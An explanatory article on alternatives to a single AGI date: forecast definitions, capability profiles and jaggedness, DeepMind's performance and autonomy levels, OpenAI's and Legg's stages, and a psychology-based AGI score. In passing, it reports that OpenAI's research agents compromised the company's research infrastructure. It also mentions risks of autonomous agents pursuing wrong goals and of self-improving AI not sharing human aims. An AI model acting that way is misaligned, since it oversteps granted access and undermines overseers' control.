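# Graded alternatives to a single AGI date: levels, time horizons and automation curves

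## Why a single AGI date is hard to define

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that would match or exceed human ability across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, gives this as the common definition in its reference note *AGI*, but cautions that definitions vary. Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 article about military technologies. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's article, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). The word "general" distinguished AGI from the AI systems of that time, which each did one job, such as filtering spam.

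Many forecasts about AGI are date forecasts, which name the year it will arrive. A graded forecast instead estimates where AI will be on a scale at stated times, such as how long a task it will be able to finish by the end of 2027. The case for graded forecasts starts with the problems with date forecasts.

### What a date forecast contains

A complete date forecast needs a definition (which abilities or tasks count), a threshold (how well a system must do them, and compared with whom) and a probability distribution over the year a system first passes that threshold. Few forecasts include all three. One that does comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart asked AI researchers similar questions in a survey.

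Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026. The definition covers every primarily non-physical occupation. To pass the threshold, a commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

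The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half the panel will agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a median of 2047. The headline year of 2050 is therefore conditional on AGI arriving this century. Multiplying the experts' conditional probabilities by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050, so AGI becomes more likely than not somewhat after 2050.

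### Profiles, baselines and jaggedness

The threshold is the hard part to define, because no AI system has a single level of ability. Each system has a capability profile, a list of scores across many abilities or tasks. Those scores mean little without a human baseline, the measured results of a stated group of people on the same tasks.

Whether a system reaches human level depends on which people it is compared with. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working under the same instructions and with the same tools as the system. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), which introduced Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", counts only adults who have the skill in question, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of literate, fluent speakers. The Forecasting Research Institute uses a 90th-percentile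 professional, a higher standard than the average member of either group, so the same system can beat the first baseline and fall short of this one.

A profile is jagged when it is far above human level in some areas and below it in others. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, by the economist Gans (2026), credits the phrase "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. People are uneven too, so *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) treats a model as jagged only to the extent that its peaks and valleys differ from those of a human group.

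The worked example is Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that newer ones have since replaced. On the AIME, a 15-question mathematics competition, it scored 13.20. The human average was 6.24, with a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of 3.5. This put the model 1.99 standard deviations above the average, in roughly the top 3% of an expert group. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, it solved 41% while people averaged 64.2%, which put it in about the bottom 16%.

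AI's strongest abilities have improved a good deal since then. The best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems with known answers, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, judges that AI is arguably already beyond human level at solving mathematical problems. Yet *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (August 2026) puts object permanence among the weakest abilities of the systems it covers, the best of which were two Gemini 3 models. Object permanence is the understanding, acquired in infancy, that a thing still exists when it is out of sight.

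### Definitions come true in different years

The argument against a single AGI date has three premises: different definitions of AGI are met in different years, a system with uneven abilities does not cross any threshold all at once, and important effects arrive both before and after any crossing.

Helen Toner, who writes on AI policy, explains why the differences between definitions of AGI did not always matter. If AI had advanced evenly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, it would have met the various definitions at about the same time. Because progress is uneven, AI meets them at different times. Toner points to serious people who claimed that AGI had already arrived in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still put it a decade or more away.

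The definitions of AGI that Morris and colleagues compared in 2024 differ greatly. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the language models of mid-2023 were already AGI because they could discuss and attempt such a wide range of things. Gary Marcus proposed tests that included cooking in an arbitrary kitchen, which requires a robot. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. On one reading, systems meet that definition only once companies have deployed them, which law or custom could delay for years after the systems are able to do the work.

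Three forecasts from 2026 give different dates for AGI, and Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis also define it differently. In November, Legg gave a 65% chance that "Minimal AGI", an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, would arrive before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Hassabis, Legg's fellow co-founder and the head of Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years as of October, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has suggested testing for it by training a system only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it derives general relativity. The Forecasting Research Institute's median forecasts are 2050 and 2047.

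How much of that spread is wording? The cleanest evidence is a single forecaster with two definitions. In an earlier interview, which The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* covers, Legg expected "full AGI", which includes feats such as devising new scientific theories, three to six years after the minimal kind. Nothing differs between those two dates except the definition, so for Legg the definition is worth three to six years. The Institute's question adds hurdles that neither Legg nor Hassabis mentions, namely the cost limit, the requirement to succeed in every occupation and the majority vote of a panel. These must push its median later, by an amount the survey cannot reveal. (The wording slips even there. A footnote to the Institute's post describes the question as one about beating "the top human performance", a higher bar than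 the 90th percentile.)

Still, differences in definition cannot account for two decades. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", meaning AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. This is a higher standard of performance than the Institute's, so AI should take longer to reach it. Yet their forecasts give it a 35–65% chance before 2028, while the Institute's median expert gave the easier standard about a 20% chance by 2039. Some of this gap comes from other differences: Lifland and colleagues impose no cost limit, assume no deliberate slowdown in their central forecast, and wrote six months later, with new evidence of rapid progress. These differences seem unlikely to add up to more than a decade. Most of the distance between 2028 and 2050 looks like real disagreement about how fast AI will improve, which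 better definitions would not remove.

Hassabis's estimates of when AGI will arrive have also changed. In an earlier interview with Big Technology, he said three to five years. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), from May, he said around 2030, with 2029 a possibility, and by October he said two to three years. His idea of AGI stayed much the same throughout, so the new estimates reflect changes in his view of the technology.

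There is also a serious argument that AI will meet the different definitions within a short time of each other. Lifland and colleagues expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers and fire all the human ones than have the world's best human team and no AI. They think AI research would then speed up so much that AI may outperform top experts in every field by the end of that year. Legg's gap of three to six years would shrink to months, and a single date would be good enough. Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, from which they calculate that AI already makes progress at the AI company Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. This evidence is striking, but it also reflects badly on their own model, since less than three months earlier even the most aggressive version gave such a speed-up less than a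 4% chance by November 2026. And a burst of progress in 2027 could bring together only the definitions that are still open, because some people already count others as met.

### A jagged system crosses no threshold cleanly

Even if everyone agreed on a definition, the date would depend on whether a system must reach human level on average or on every task. Gemini 2.5 Pro's two scores average 0.49 standard deviations above the human mean, so it passes the first test but fails the second. Forecasters differ on this point. Hassabis told Big Technology that AGI should show "pretty consistent, robust behavior across the board for all cognitive tasks", while the Forecasting Research Institute lets a system fail a tenth of the tasks in each occupation. Because AI abilities are uneven, years may pass between the first system to meet the loosest of these standards and the first to meet the strictest.

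Users also run into a model's weak spots more often than an average suggests. Gans compares a model's knowledge to a bridge with one span of 2 metres and one of 8. The average span is 5 metres, but somebody walking across spends 80% of the distance on the longer, weaker one, so the average span underfoot is 6.8 metres. If engineers double the number of pylons, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still spends 80% of the distance on the weaker one. In Gans's account, scaling up likewise improves reliability everywhere without making it more even. This is a theoretical result, but the August 2026 profiles are consistent with it. The systems differed in their overall level, while the order of their strong and weak abilities stayed largely the same.

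The best reply is that AI systems' weak abilities are catching up with their strong ones. When Morris and colleagues repeated their 2026 calculation for Gemini 3 Pro, the visual puzzle score had risen from 1.02 standard deviations below the human average to 0.47 above it, while the mathematics score had risen only from 1.99 to 2.29 above it. The overall profile was higher and more even. If this continues, a forecaster could define the AGI date as the day a system's weakest ability crosses the threshold, which would be a definite date.

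Two tests are weak evidence for this, and Morris and colleagues offer them only to illustrate the method. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner argues that we should expect abilities to remain extremely uneven. Mineault (2026) suggests in *Cognitive Dark Matter* that this is because some brain functions shape what people do but are hard to infer from behaviour, so the usual training data carries little trace of them. If that is right, more of the same data will not fix those weaknesses, though new kinds of data might. Which ability is weakest also depends on which abilities are on the list, and Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the available tests for learning, attention, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking) and social cognition. Without adequate tests, nobody can date the point at which the last weak ability reaches the required level.

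### Effects before and after the crossing

People mostly want an AGI date because they expect job losses, scientific breakthroughs and new dangers to arrive then. Some of these effects have already begun. Hassabis told Axios that Mythos, a powerful model from Anthropic, had shown how unprepared businesses and governments were, and called it "a good warning shot across the bow". In the same interview, he put AGI around 2030, about four years later.

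Other effects of AI lag behind its capabilities. The essay *AGI is not a milestone* argues that no capability threshold will bring sudden impacts, so a company's announcement of AGI would give businesses and policymakers nothing to act on. Developments in mathematics and the wider economy in 2026 fit this view so far. By October, AI had solved hundreds of open math problems, far ahead of almost everyone's forecasts, but Todd could find no large effect on GDP or employment. At the end of 2025, people were using AI for about 5.7% of work tasks.

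But one threshold might be different. A company whose AI does research better than its best people can have that AI build its successor, which can then build the next. Lifland and colleagues fear this because they think companies are not on track to make such a system share human aims. If they are right, the largest effects would come soon after this threshold was crossed, and its date would be among the most useful things a government could know. The disagreement is about how much automated research speeds up further progress. In May, Hassabis saw only "soft self-improvement", with coding agents making engineers more productive, though all the leading laboratories were working towards more.

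This objection seems right, but it only justifies dating a specific event, not "AGI". Toner similarly recommends that anyone who expects an abrupt change name the milestone that would trigger it and explain why, whether that is fully automated AI research or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. If change is gradual, there is no such moment to date, and a scale is more suitable. Forecasters have proposed three kinds. One sorts systems into levels by how well they perform and across how wide a range of tasks. Another measures the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need. The third tracks the share of tasks that AI can do, or already does, from year to year.

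## Levels of performance and generality

The best-known levels of AGI come from Google DeepMind. In *Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-dickstein and colleagues (2023) proposed them as a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. The scheme, which they revised in September 2025, rates a system on both performance (how well it does a task compared with people) and generality (how wide a range of tasks it does at that standard).

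### The Google DeepMind matrix

Morris and colleagues began with nine existing definitions of AGI, from the Turing test to OpenAI's charter, and used their strengths and faults to work out what a good definition should do. They settled on six principles:

1. Judge a system by what it can do, not by how it does it. It need not think as people do, or be conscious.
2. Count both generality and performance. A chatbot that will attempt anything but often gets it wrong is not enough.
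3. Count cognitive tasks, not physical ones. Physical skills make a system more general, but AGI does not require them. It does require metacognitive abilities, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help.
4. Ask what a system could do, not whether anyone has put it to use.
5. Test it on tasks that people value in real life, even if these are harder to score than the usual AI tests. The value can be social or artistic as well as economic.
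6. Describe the path to AGI, not a single endpoint, so that policymakers also pay attention to the risks along the way.

The result is a matrix with six rows for performance and two columns for generality. Narrow systems do one clearly defined task or set of tasks, while general systems do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples |
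|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks online |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 and Gemini, as of 2023 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | None as of 2023 |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None as of 2023 |
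| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None as of 2023 |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None as of 2023; a system here would be an artificial superintelligence |

Level 4 used to be called "Virtuoso", as in Morris's (2024) summary of *Levels of AGI* for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The 2025 revision renamed it "Exceptional" to describe the level better, but kept the 99th-percentile standard.

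The levels are unevenly spaced. If skilled adults' scores on a task follow a bell curve, Competent begins at their average, Expert at 1.28 standard deviations above it and Exceptional at 2.33. Superhuman has no fixed position because it depends on how good the best person alive is. Level 1 compares systems with less skilled people, so a system moving from Level 1 to Level 2 faces both a higher standard and a more skilled comparison group.

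By these performance levels, Gemini 2.5 Pro would be Expert in mathematics, where it scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average, but only Emerging on visual puzzles, where it scored about one below. Gemini 3 Pro would move up to Competent on the puzzles and still be Expert in mathematics, where its score of 2.29 is just short of Exceptional.

"Levels of AGI" calls its own placements approximate, and at least one seems to break the paper's rules. It rates the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because the pictures are better than most people could draw. But the percentiles are supposed to refer to adults who have the skill, so DALL-E 2 should be compared with people who can draw, and it often gave its figures the wrong number of fingers.

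The levels can still help people who give different years for "AGI" check whether they mean the same thing. Morris and colleagues place the claim that 2023's chatbots were already AGI at the Emerging level, Legg's early definition at Competent, and the definition in OpenAI's charter at Exceptional. Among recent forecasts, the Forecasting Research Institute's question about outperforming 90th-percentile professionals is roughly Expert AGI with a cost limit, and the "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" of Lifland and colleagues is close to Superhuman.

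### How many tasks are "most"?

A general system's level is the lowest performance it achieves across "most" tasks. A Competent AGI must match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, though it may be Expert or Superhuman on some.

A system's level can depend heavily on what "most" means. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, and a system is Expert on 60, Competent on 30 and Emerging on 10. If "most" means more than half, the system is an Expert AGI. If it means at least 90%, the system is a Competent AGI. If it means at least 95%, the system is an Emerging AGI, the same level as ChatGPT in 2023.

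Morris and colleagues call the exact share of tasks required an open research question, but they expect it to be very high and probably below 100%, because a system with broad but imperfect abilities would already have a large impact. People do not perform consistently across all tasks either, and we still call them generally intelligent.

"Levels of AGI" does not supply the list of tasks either. Writing one would be immensely complex, and the paper calls for many organisations and disciplines to take part. Nobody can list everything a general intelligence could do, so the paper proposes a "living benchmark" to which testers would keep adding tasks. It is sensible not to fix a pass mark, such as 90%, before the test is written, because whoever writes it could move a system up a level by adding twenty easy tasks or down a level by adding twenty hard ones.

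But "Levels of AGI" also leans towards different answers in different places about how much of the benchmark a system must pass. It allows for a system that passes the majority, but also says the required share will probably be very high. It also says that testers can show a system is not an AGI at a given level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. A jagged system, which is much better at some tasks than others, could easily pass by the majority standard and fail by the other two. Other researchers have since proposed exact formulas for turning a system's profile of abilities into a level, but the matrix does not contain one.

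Another open question is whether some tasks should be compulsory. The obvious candidates are metacognitive: learning new skills, knowing when to ask for help and understanding what other people think. There is a good case for making learning compulsory, because developers cannot prepare a system for every possible use, and a system that cannot learn will eventually be given a job it cannot do. The drawback is that one weak ability could then keep a system at Level 1 even if it outperformed professionals at nearly everything else.

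"Levels of AGI" also leaves open whether the people in the comparison may use tools, including AI. For example, it may be more useful to compare a self-driving car with a driver who has modern safety aids than with one who has none. The choice could matter a great deal for office work in 2026. If skilled adults are allowed to use AI, the 50th percentile rises every time AI improves, and a new system has to outperform a person using the previous one.

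### From the chatbots of 2023 to late 2026

In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated the leading chatbots Competent at some tasks, such as writing short essays and simple code, but still Emerging at most others, including mathematics and factual accuracy. This made them Emerging AGI overall. The 2025 revision kept that assessment, so the matrix has no official placement for newer systems.

Mathematics, at least, is no longer a weakness. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for a model released in September 2026, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath problems and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a system explores and solves unfamiliar environments. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, said the model used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. OpenAI reported a lower score, 72.6%,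 on OSWorld 2.0, a set of computer-use tasks.

People at the leading companies drew opposite conclusions. At the launch, OpenAI's Greg Brockman said that AGI was here, the newsletter Latent Space reported. In the same month Legg, who co-developed the matrix, told the Financial Times that it was premature to say so. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) covers Legg's remarks and the launch essay of the new institute, which Legg, Hassabis and James Manyika direct. The essay defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. According to the essay, current systems still fail at some basic tasks, but the directors expect developers to close those gaps soon.

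Both positions are defensible on the matrix. If "most" means a simple majority, the best systems of late 2026 are probably at least Competent AGI. If it means nearly every task, or if a system must be able to keep learning on the job for months, they may well still be Emerging. These judgments are tentative because nobody has tested the systems on an agreed list of tasks. Nobody can now determine whether a 2023 forecast that AI would reach Level 2 by the end of 2026 was right.

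### Autonomy levels

The matrix covers what a system can do, not how much people let it do on its own. Morris and colleagues put that on a separate scale:

| Autonomy level | Who does what | AI that makes this arrangement likely |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | A person does everything | None |
| 1: Tool | A person controls the task and automates minor parts of it | Competent Narrow AI |
| 2: Consultant | AI does substantial work, but only when a person asks | Expert Narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
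| 3: Collaborator | A person and an AI work as equals and agree on goals | Expert Narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4: Expert | AI leads, while a person gives guidance or does parts of the task | Expert AGI |
| 5: Agent | AI works fully autonomously | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

"Levels of AGI" argues that better capabilities "unlock" more autonomy but do not require anyone to use it. For example, a teacher may want pupils to write without AI. Each level of autonomy also brings its own risks. People may trust an AI consultant too much or grow attached to an AI collaborator. An AI expert could displace workers on a large scale, and a fully autonomous agent might pursue the wrong goals.

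Keeping autonomy separate was sensible, because companies do not wait for a system to reach the matching capability level before giving it autonomy. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour. On July 20, OpenAI had temporarily shut down the service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Morris and colleagues assume that a Level 5 agent behaves as people intend without constant oversight and knows when to consult them. These agents evidently did not, yet they had enough freedom to do damage. "Unlock" is therefore a slightly misleading word, since a company can give a system more autonomy than its abilities justify.

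### The comparison with self-driving cars

The authors hoped their levels would do for AGI what the levels of driving automation did for cars, which in their view was to make clear discussion of policy and progress possible. SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes the driving levels, which run from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation).

The driving levels are more like the autonomy scale than the matrix. They describe how a person and a car divide the driving, including whether the person must keep watching the road, which a percentile doesn't show. Morris and colleagues treat the driving levels and the matrix separately. In their example, a car at driving Level 5 would probably be a Level 4 or 5 Narrow AI in the matrix, and people might still prefer a Level 0 car for lessons, driving tests or fun.

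Driving is also a single activity. The SAE scale includes a kind of generality, since a Level 4 car drives itself only under certain conditions and a Level 5 car does so everywhere. But roads and weather are far easier to list than cognitive tasks, and there is little dispute about what counts as driving.

The comparison is weakest on risk, where policymakers would most want to use it. Morris and colleagues suggest that below Expert AGI the risks mostly come from what people do with AI, that Expert AGI is likely to bring job displacement, and that the most extreme dangers are most likely at Exceptional and above. But in a jagged system, one strong ability can pose a serious danger whatever the overall level. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test. On August 7, before its release, OpenAI restricted work on the model to more secure research environments because of preliminary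 evidence that its cyber capabilities might be critical. That decision did not require classifying the model as Competent or Expert AGI.

"Levels of AGI" warns that the order in which AI acquires skills matters, and that strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning might be a dangerous combination. It also mentions Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which are modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories. Each level specifies particular dangerous capabilities and the precautions they require. This seems a better design than an overall rating for deciding on safeguards.

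### OpenAI's five stages

Several companies and researchers use something simpler than a matrix, a single ladder of stages. OpenAI showed one to its staff on July 9, 2024, and Bloomberg reported it two days later, according to PYMNTS, a business news site. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the stages:

1. Chatbots, which can hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners, which solve problems at a human level.
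3. Agents, which can take actions.
4. Innovators, which can aid in invention.
5. Organizations, which can do the work of an organization.

OpenAI believed at the time that it was at the first stage and approaching the second. Fortune (2024) remarked that the tiers might make the company's progress towards AGI look systematic and metrics-based. However, the tiers included few metrics. PYMNTS gives two: a Reasoner solves problems as well as a person with a doctorate, and an Agent can spend several days acting for a user. It is unclear how much a system must help with an invention to count as an Innovator.

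The stages are also defined by different criteria. "Chatbots" refers to a way of using AI, "Reasoners" to a standard of performance, "Agents" to a degree of independence and "Innovators" to a kind of result. Unlike the Google DeepMind matrix, where the percentile rises with each level, the stages have no single quantity that increases from one to the next. Their order is therefore a prediction, possibly wrong, that AI will acquire these abilities in that sequence.

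OpenAI later set two goals with dates, which makes them much easier to use as forecasts. In October 2025, its chief executive Sam Altman predicted that AI would work at the level of a research intern by September 2026, and that a stronger automated researcher would follow by March 2028, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* recounts. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal. By "research intern" it means AI that can complete clearly specified pieces of research "under human direction", some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. The later "automated AI researcher" would advance deep learning and alignment research under human supervision.

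The intern goal is a partial success for this kind of forecasting. Altman named the stage and the target month eleven months in advance, and the company says it got there on time. However, OpenAI chose the goal, supplied the definition and judged the result itself. The definition is also lenient, because "under human direction" allows any amount of help. Between January and July, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. That is compatible with having a research intern but would be harder to reconcile with having a researcher. OpenAI has not said how many interventions would be too many.

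### Legg's three stages

Shane Legg distinguishes minimal AGI, full AGI, which covers the whole human range, and superintelligence, which goes far beyond full AGI. In Google DeepMind's podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he explained why the bar for minimal AGI is what people can typically do. If the bar were lower, the system would fail at things we expect of people in general, and if it were much higher, many people would fail it too. Legg has tried several times to define superintelligence but found a significant problem with every attempt.

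Unlike the matrix, this ladder comes with a test for its first stage, minimal AGI. Testers would start with a large set of tasks, perhaps thousands, on which they know how people typically perform. A system that fails any of them is not a minimal AGI. If it passes them all, a team gets a month or two to look for a cognitive task that people can typically do and the system cannot. The team may examine the system's inner workings as well as its answers. The system fails if they find such a task, but otherwise Legg would treat it as AGI for most practical purposes.

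This settles two questions that the matrix leaves open, because the required share is 100% and every task is compulsory. It also makes minimal AGI different from Competent AGI, even though Morris and colleagues say their Competent level fits Legg's early definition best. One of Legg's examples of what AI did badly in December 2025 was counting the lines that meet at a point in a diagram. A system that couldn't do this but matched the median accountant, translator and programmer could be a Competent AGI, but not a minimal one. A system with every ordinary human ability but no professional skills would be a minimal AGI, but not a Competent one.

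Because the test is so strict, a single odd failure could put off the date of minimal AGI for years, even if it had no practical importance. The result would also depend on the team's skill and how long it searched. Still, somebody could actually run this test, unlike one that requires "most tasks" without listing them.

In the same Google DeepMind interview, Legg said that a single dimension cannot capture AI's capability, because a system may be superhuman at some things and fragile at others. People who do not know which is which will misjudge both the opportunities and the risks.

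### Do the stages come in order?

In a ladder of levels, each stage is supposed to include the abilities of the stages below it. Sometimes this is true by definition. A system at the 99th percentile on a task is also above the 90th, and a full AGI can do whatever people typically do, because that is part of the human range. OpenAI's stages don't necessarily work this way, since a system could aid in invention without being able to work alone for several days.

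VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that over ten days in November 2026, AI helped produce a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. It also helped prove a major separation between algebraic complexity classes, which group problems by how much calculation they need. This work counts as aiding in invention, OpenAI's fourth stage. Yet the third stage calls for several days of independent work, and only months earlier OpenAI's agents had often needed help with tasks of less than a day.

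Legg's ladder has a similar problem, because AI has reached part of the second stage, full AGI, before completing the first, minimal AGI. One of Legg's examples of what separates the two was new theories in mathematics, and AI is now producing mathematics that the best human mathematicians had failed to find. But Google DeepMind's leaders say that it fails at some basic tasks.

OpenAI's wording for an Innovator was only "aid in invention", which leaves room for people to do some of the important work. VentureBeat notes that human researchers still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and interpret the results. If an Innovator had to choose its own problems, AI would not have reached the fourth stage either, and the order of the stages would still hold. But adopting that stricter definition would change what the stage means after the results are in.

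It is less clear how bad AI's research judgement is. OpenAI reports that people still choose what its research focuses on, which ideas and results deserve more work, and whether to scale up, pause or release a system. This does not prove that AI would make these decisions badly, since a company might leave them to people in order to stay in control. OpenAI says that preserving human control is a condition for going further.

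OpenAI also sorted its agents' output into six phases of AI research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. All categories grew between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a very small share. That share is also weak evidence of how much planning agents do, because a plan is much shorter than the code that implements it and would be a small part of the text even if agents did all the planning.

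The interventions are better evidence because they show people stepping in on tasks they had already handed over. However, some may have been minor clarifications, and the figures stop in July, before the release of GPT-6 Astra. Overall, the evidence suggests that AI's judgement in ordinary research lags well behind its ability to prove theorems, but it doesn't show how large the gap is.

A plausible reason for the gap is that mathematicians had already stated the Riemann hypothesis precisely and agreed that it mattered, and a computer could check every step of the answer. Much of ordinary research lacks those advantages. A researcher has to decide which question is worth a month's work, whether a disappointing result reflects a bad idea or a bad experiment, and when to give up. Making these decisions is also most of the difference between OpenAI's intern, which gets well-defined tasks, and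 its automated researcher. The proofs of November 2026 are therefore a poor guide to whether OpenAI will meet its March 2028 goal.

Defenders of ladders can reply that stages are meant to date completion. Legg's stages then cannot come in the wrong order, because any system that has completed full AGI has also completed minimal AGI. This makes the ladder a consistent basis for forecasts, but it also makes the forecasts less informative. Someone told in 2023 that minimal AGI would come first and full AGI some years later would naturally have expected everyday competence before great theorems, and would have prepared for the wrong thing. To anticipate the theorems, they would have needed a forecast specifically for mathematics.

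## Measuring a system's profile across many abilities

To use the level matrix, somebody has to list the tasks that make up general intelligence. Two groups have taken their lists from psychology, where researchers have tested people's mental abilities one by one for more than a century. Their frameworks differ in which people they compare a system with and in how they treat tools such as web search.

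### An AGI score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It scores AI systems against this definition from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI.

The list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists built the theory by giving people many different tests and looking for scores that rise and fall together. If people who are good at repeating digits backwards also tend to be good at reordering words, a shared ability such as working memory may explain both. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as working memory below it, and narrow abilities, such as finding the rule behind a pattern, at the bottom. Since about 2000, almost all major intelligence tests that clinicians give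 individuals have followed this structure to some degree.

Hendrycks and colleagues adapt the theory into ten domains worth 10 points each:

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra, geometry or calculus | 4 | 10 |
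| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule for sorting cards | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the main conflict in a film from last weekend | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
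| Auditory processing | Say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in 60 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Hendrycks and colleagues split each domain's points among narrower abilities. In reasoning, for instance, induction gets four of the ten points and planning gets one. They weighted the domains equally to reward breadth, but accept that other weights would be reasonable.

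Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples, but graders test a system by hand with the best material available instead of using a fixed exam. This makes it harder for a company to raise its score by training on the questions. But two graders may score the same system differently, so people forecasting an AGI score need to specify whose score counts. The top mark is also a higher standard than "well-educated" suggests, because it represents a person who has mastered everything on the list, which most people with a college degree have not.

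GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4, but at least 12 of those points came from visual and auditory processing, where GPT-4 scored zero because the version tested worked only with text. Mathematics and reasoning account for another 13.

Both models got four of the six points for producing ideas fluently, but none of the four for avoiding hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, report that GPT-5 hallucinated on more than 30% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of very specific facts taken without internet access. Long-term memory storage was the only domain where both models scored zero. Their training ended before release, so they could not carry what they learned in one conversation into the next.

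Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Khoja and Hiscott reach these estimates by examining where models still fall short. On one set of spatial reasoning tests, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in 2025, against a human average of 88.9%, so they expect ordinary engineering to close that gap. They expect the same in every other domain except long-term memory storage, which they think needs a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models of 2024. They have less evidence for this optimism in intuitive physics, where the best models could tell plausible videos from impossible ones only slightly better than chance.

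The forecast depends heavily on the memory breakthrough. Even a model with full marks everywhere else would need more than half of the memory storage points to pass 95%.

These scores are all out of date. The website that Hendrycks and colleagues run for the definition listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and no scores for newer models seem to have followed. Newer models would certainly score higher on some abilities. The three points GPT-5 lost in reasoning were for induction and adapting to unstated rules, which are close to what ARC-AGI-3 tests. In mid-2026 ARC Prize (2026) still called that test's game-like environments hard for AI, but by September GPT-6 Astra had a nearly perfect score. That score is little evidence of whether a model can remember last weekend's film, so the largest gap in GPT-5's profile may or may not have closed.

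### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

The framework Burnell and colleagues published in March 2026 also has ten parts, but different ones. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions, which include planning and switching between approaches. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require several basic faculties at once. The framework does not treat mathematics or speed as a separate faculty. Speed depends partly on hardware and networks, but Burnell and colleagues would still measure it.

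They propose a three-step protocol:

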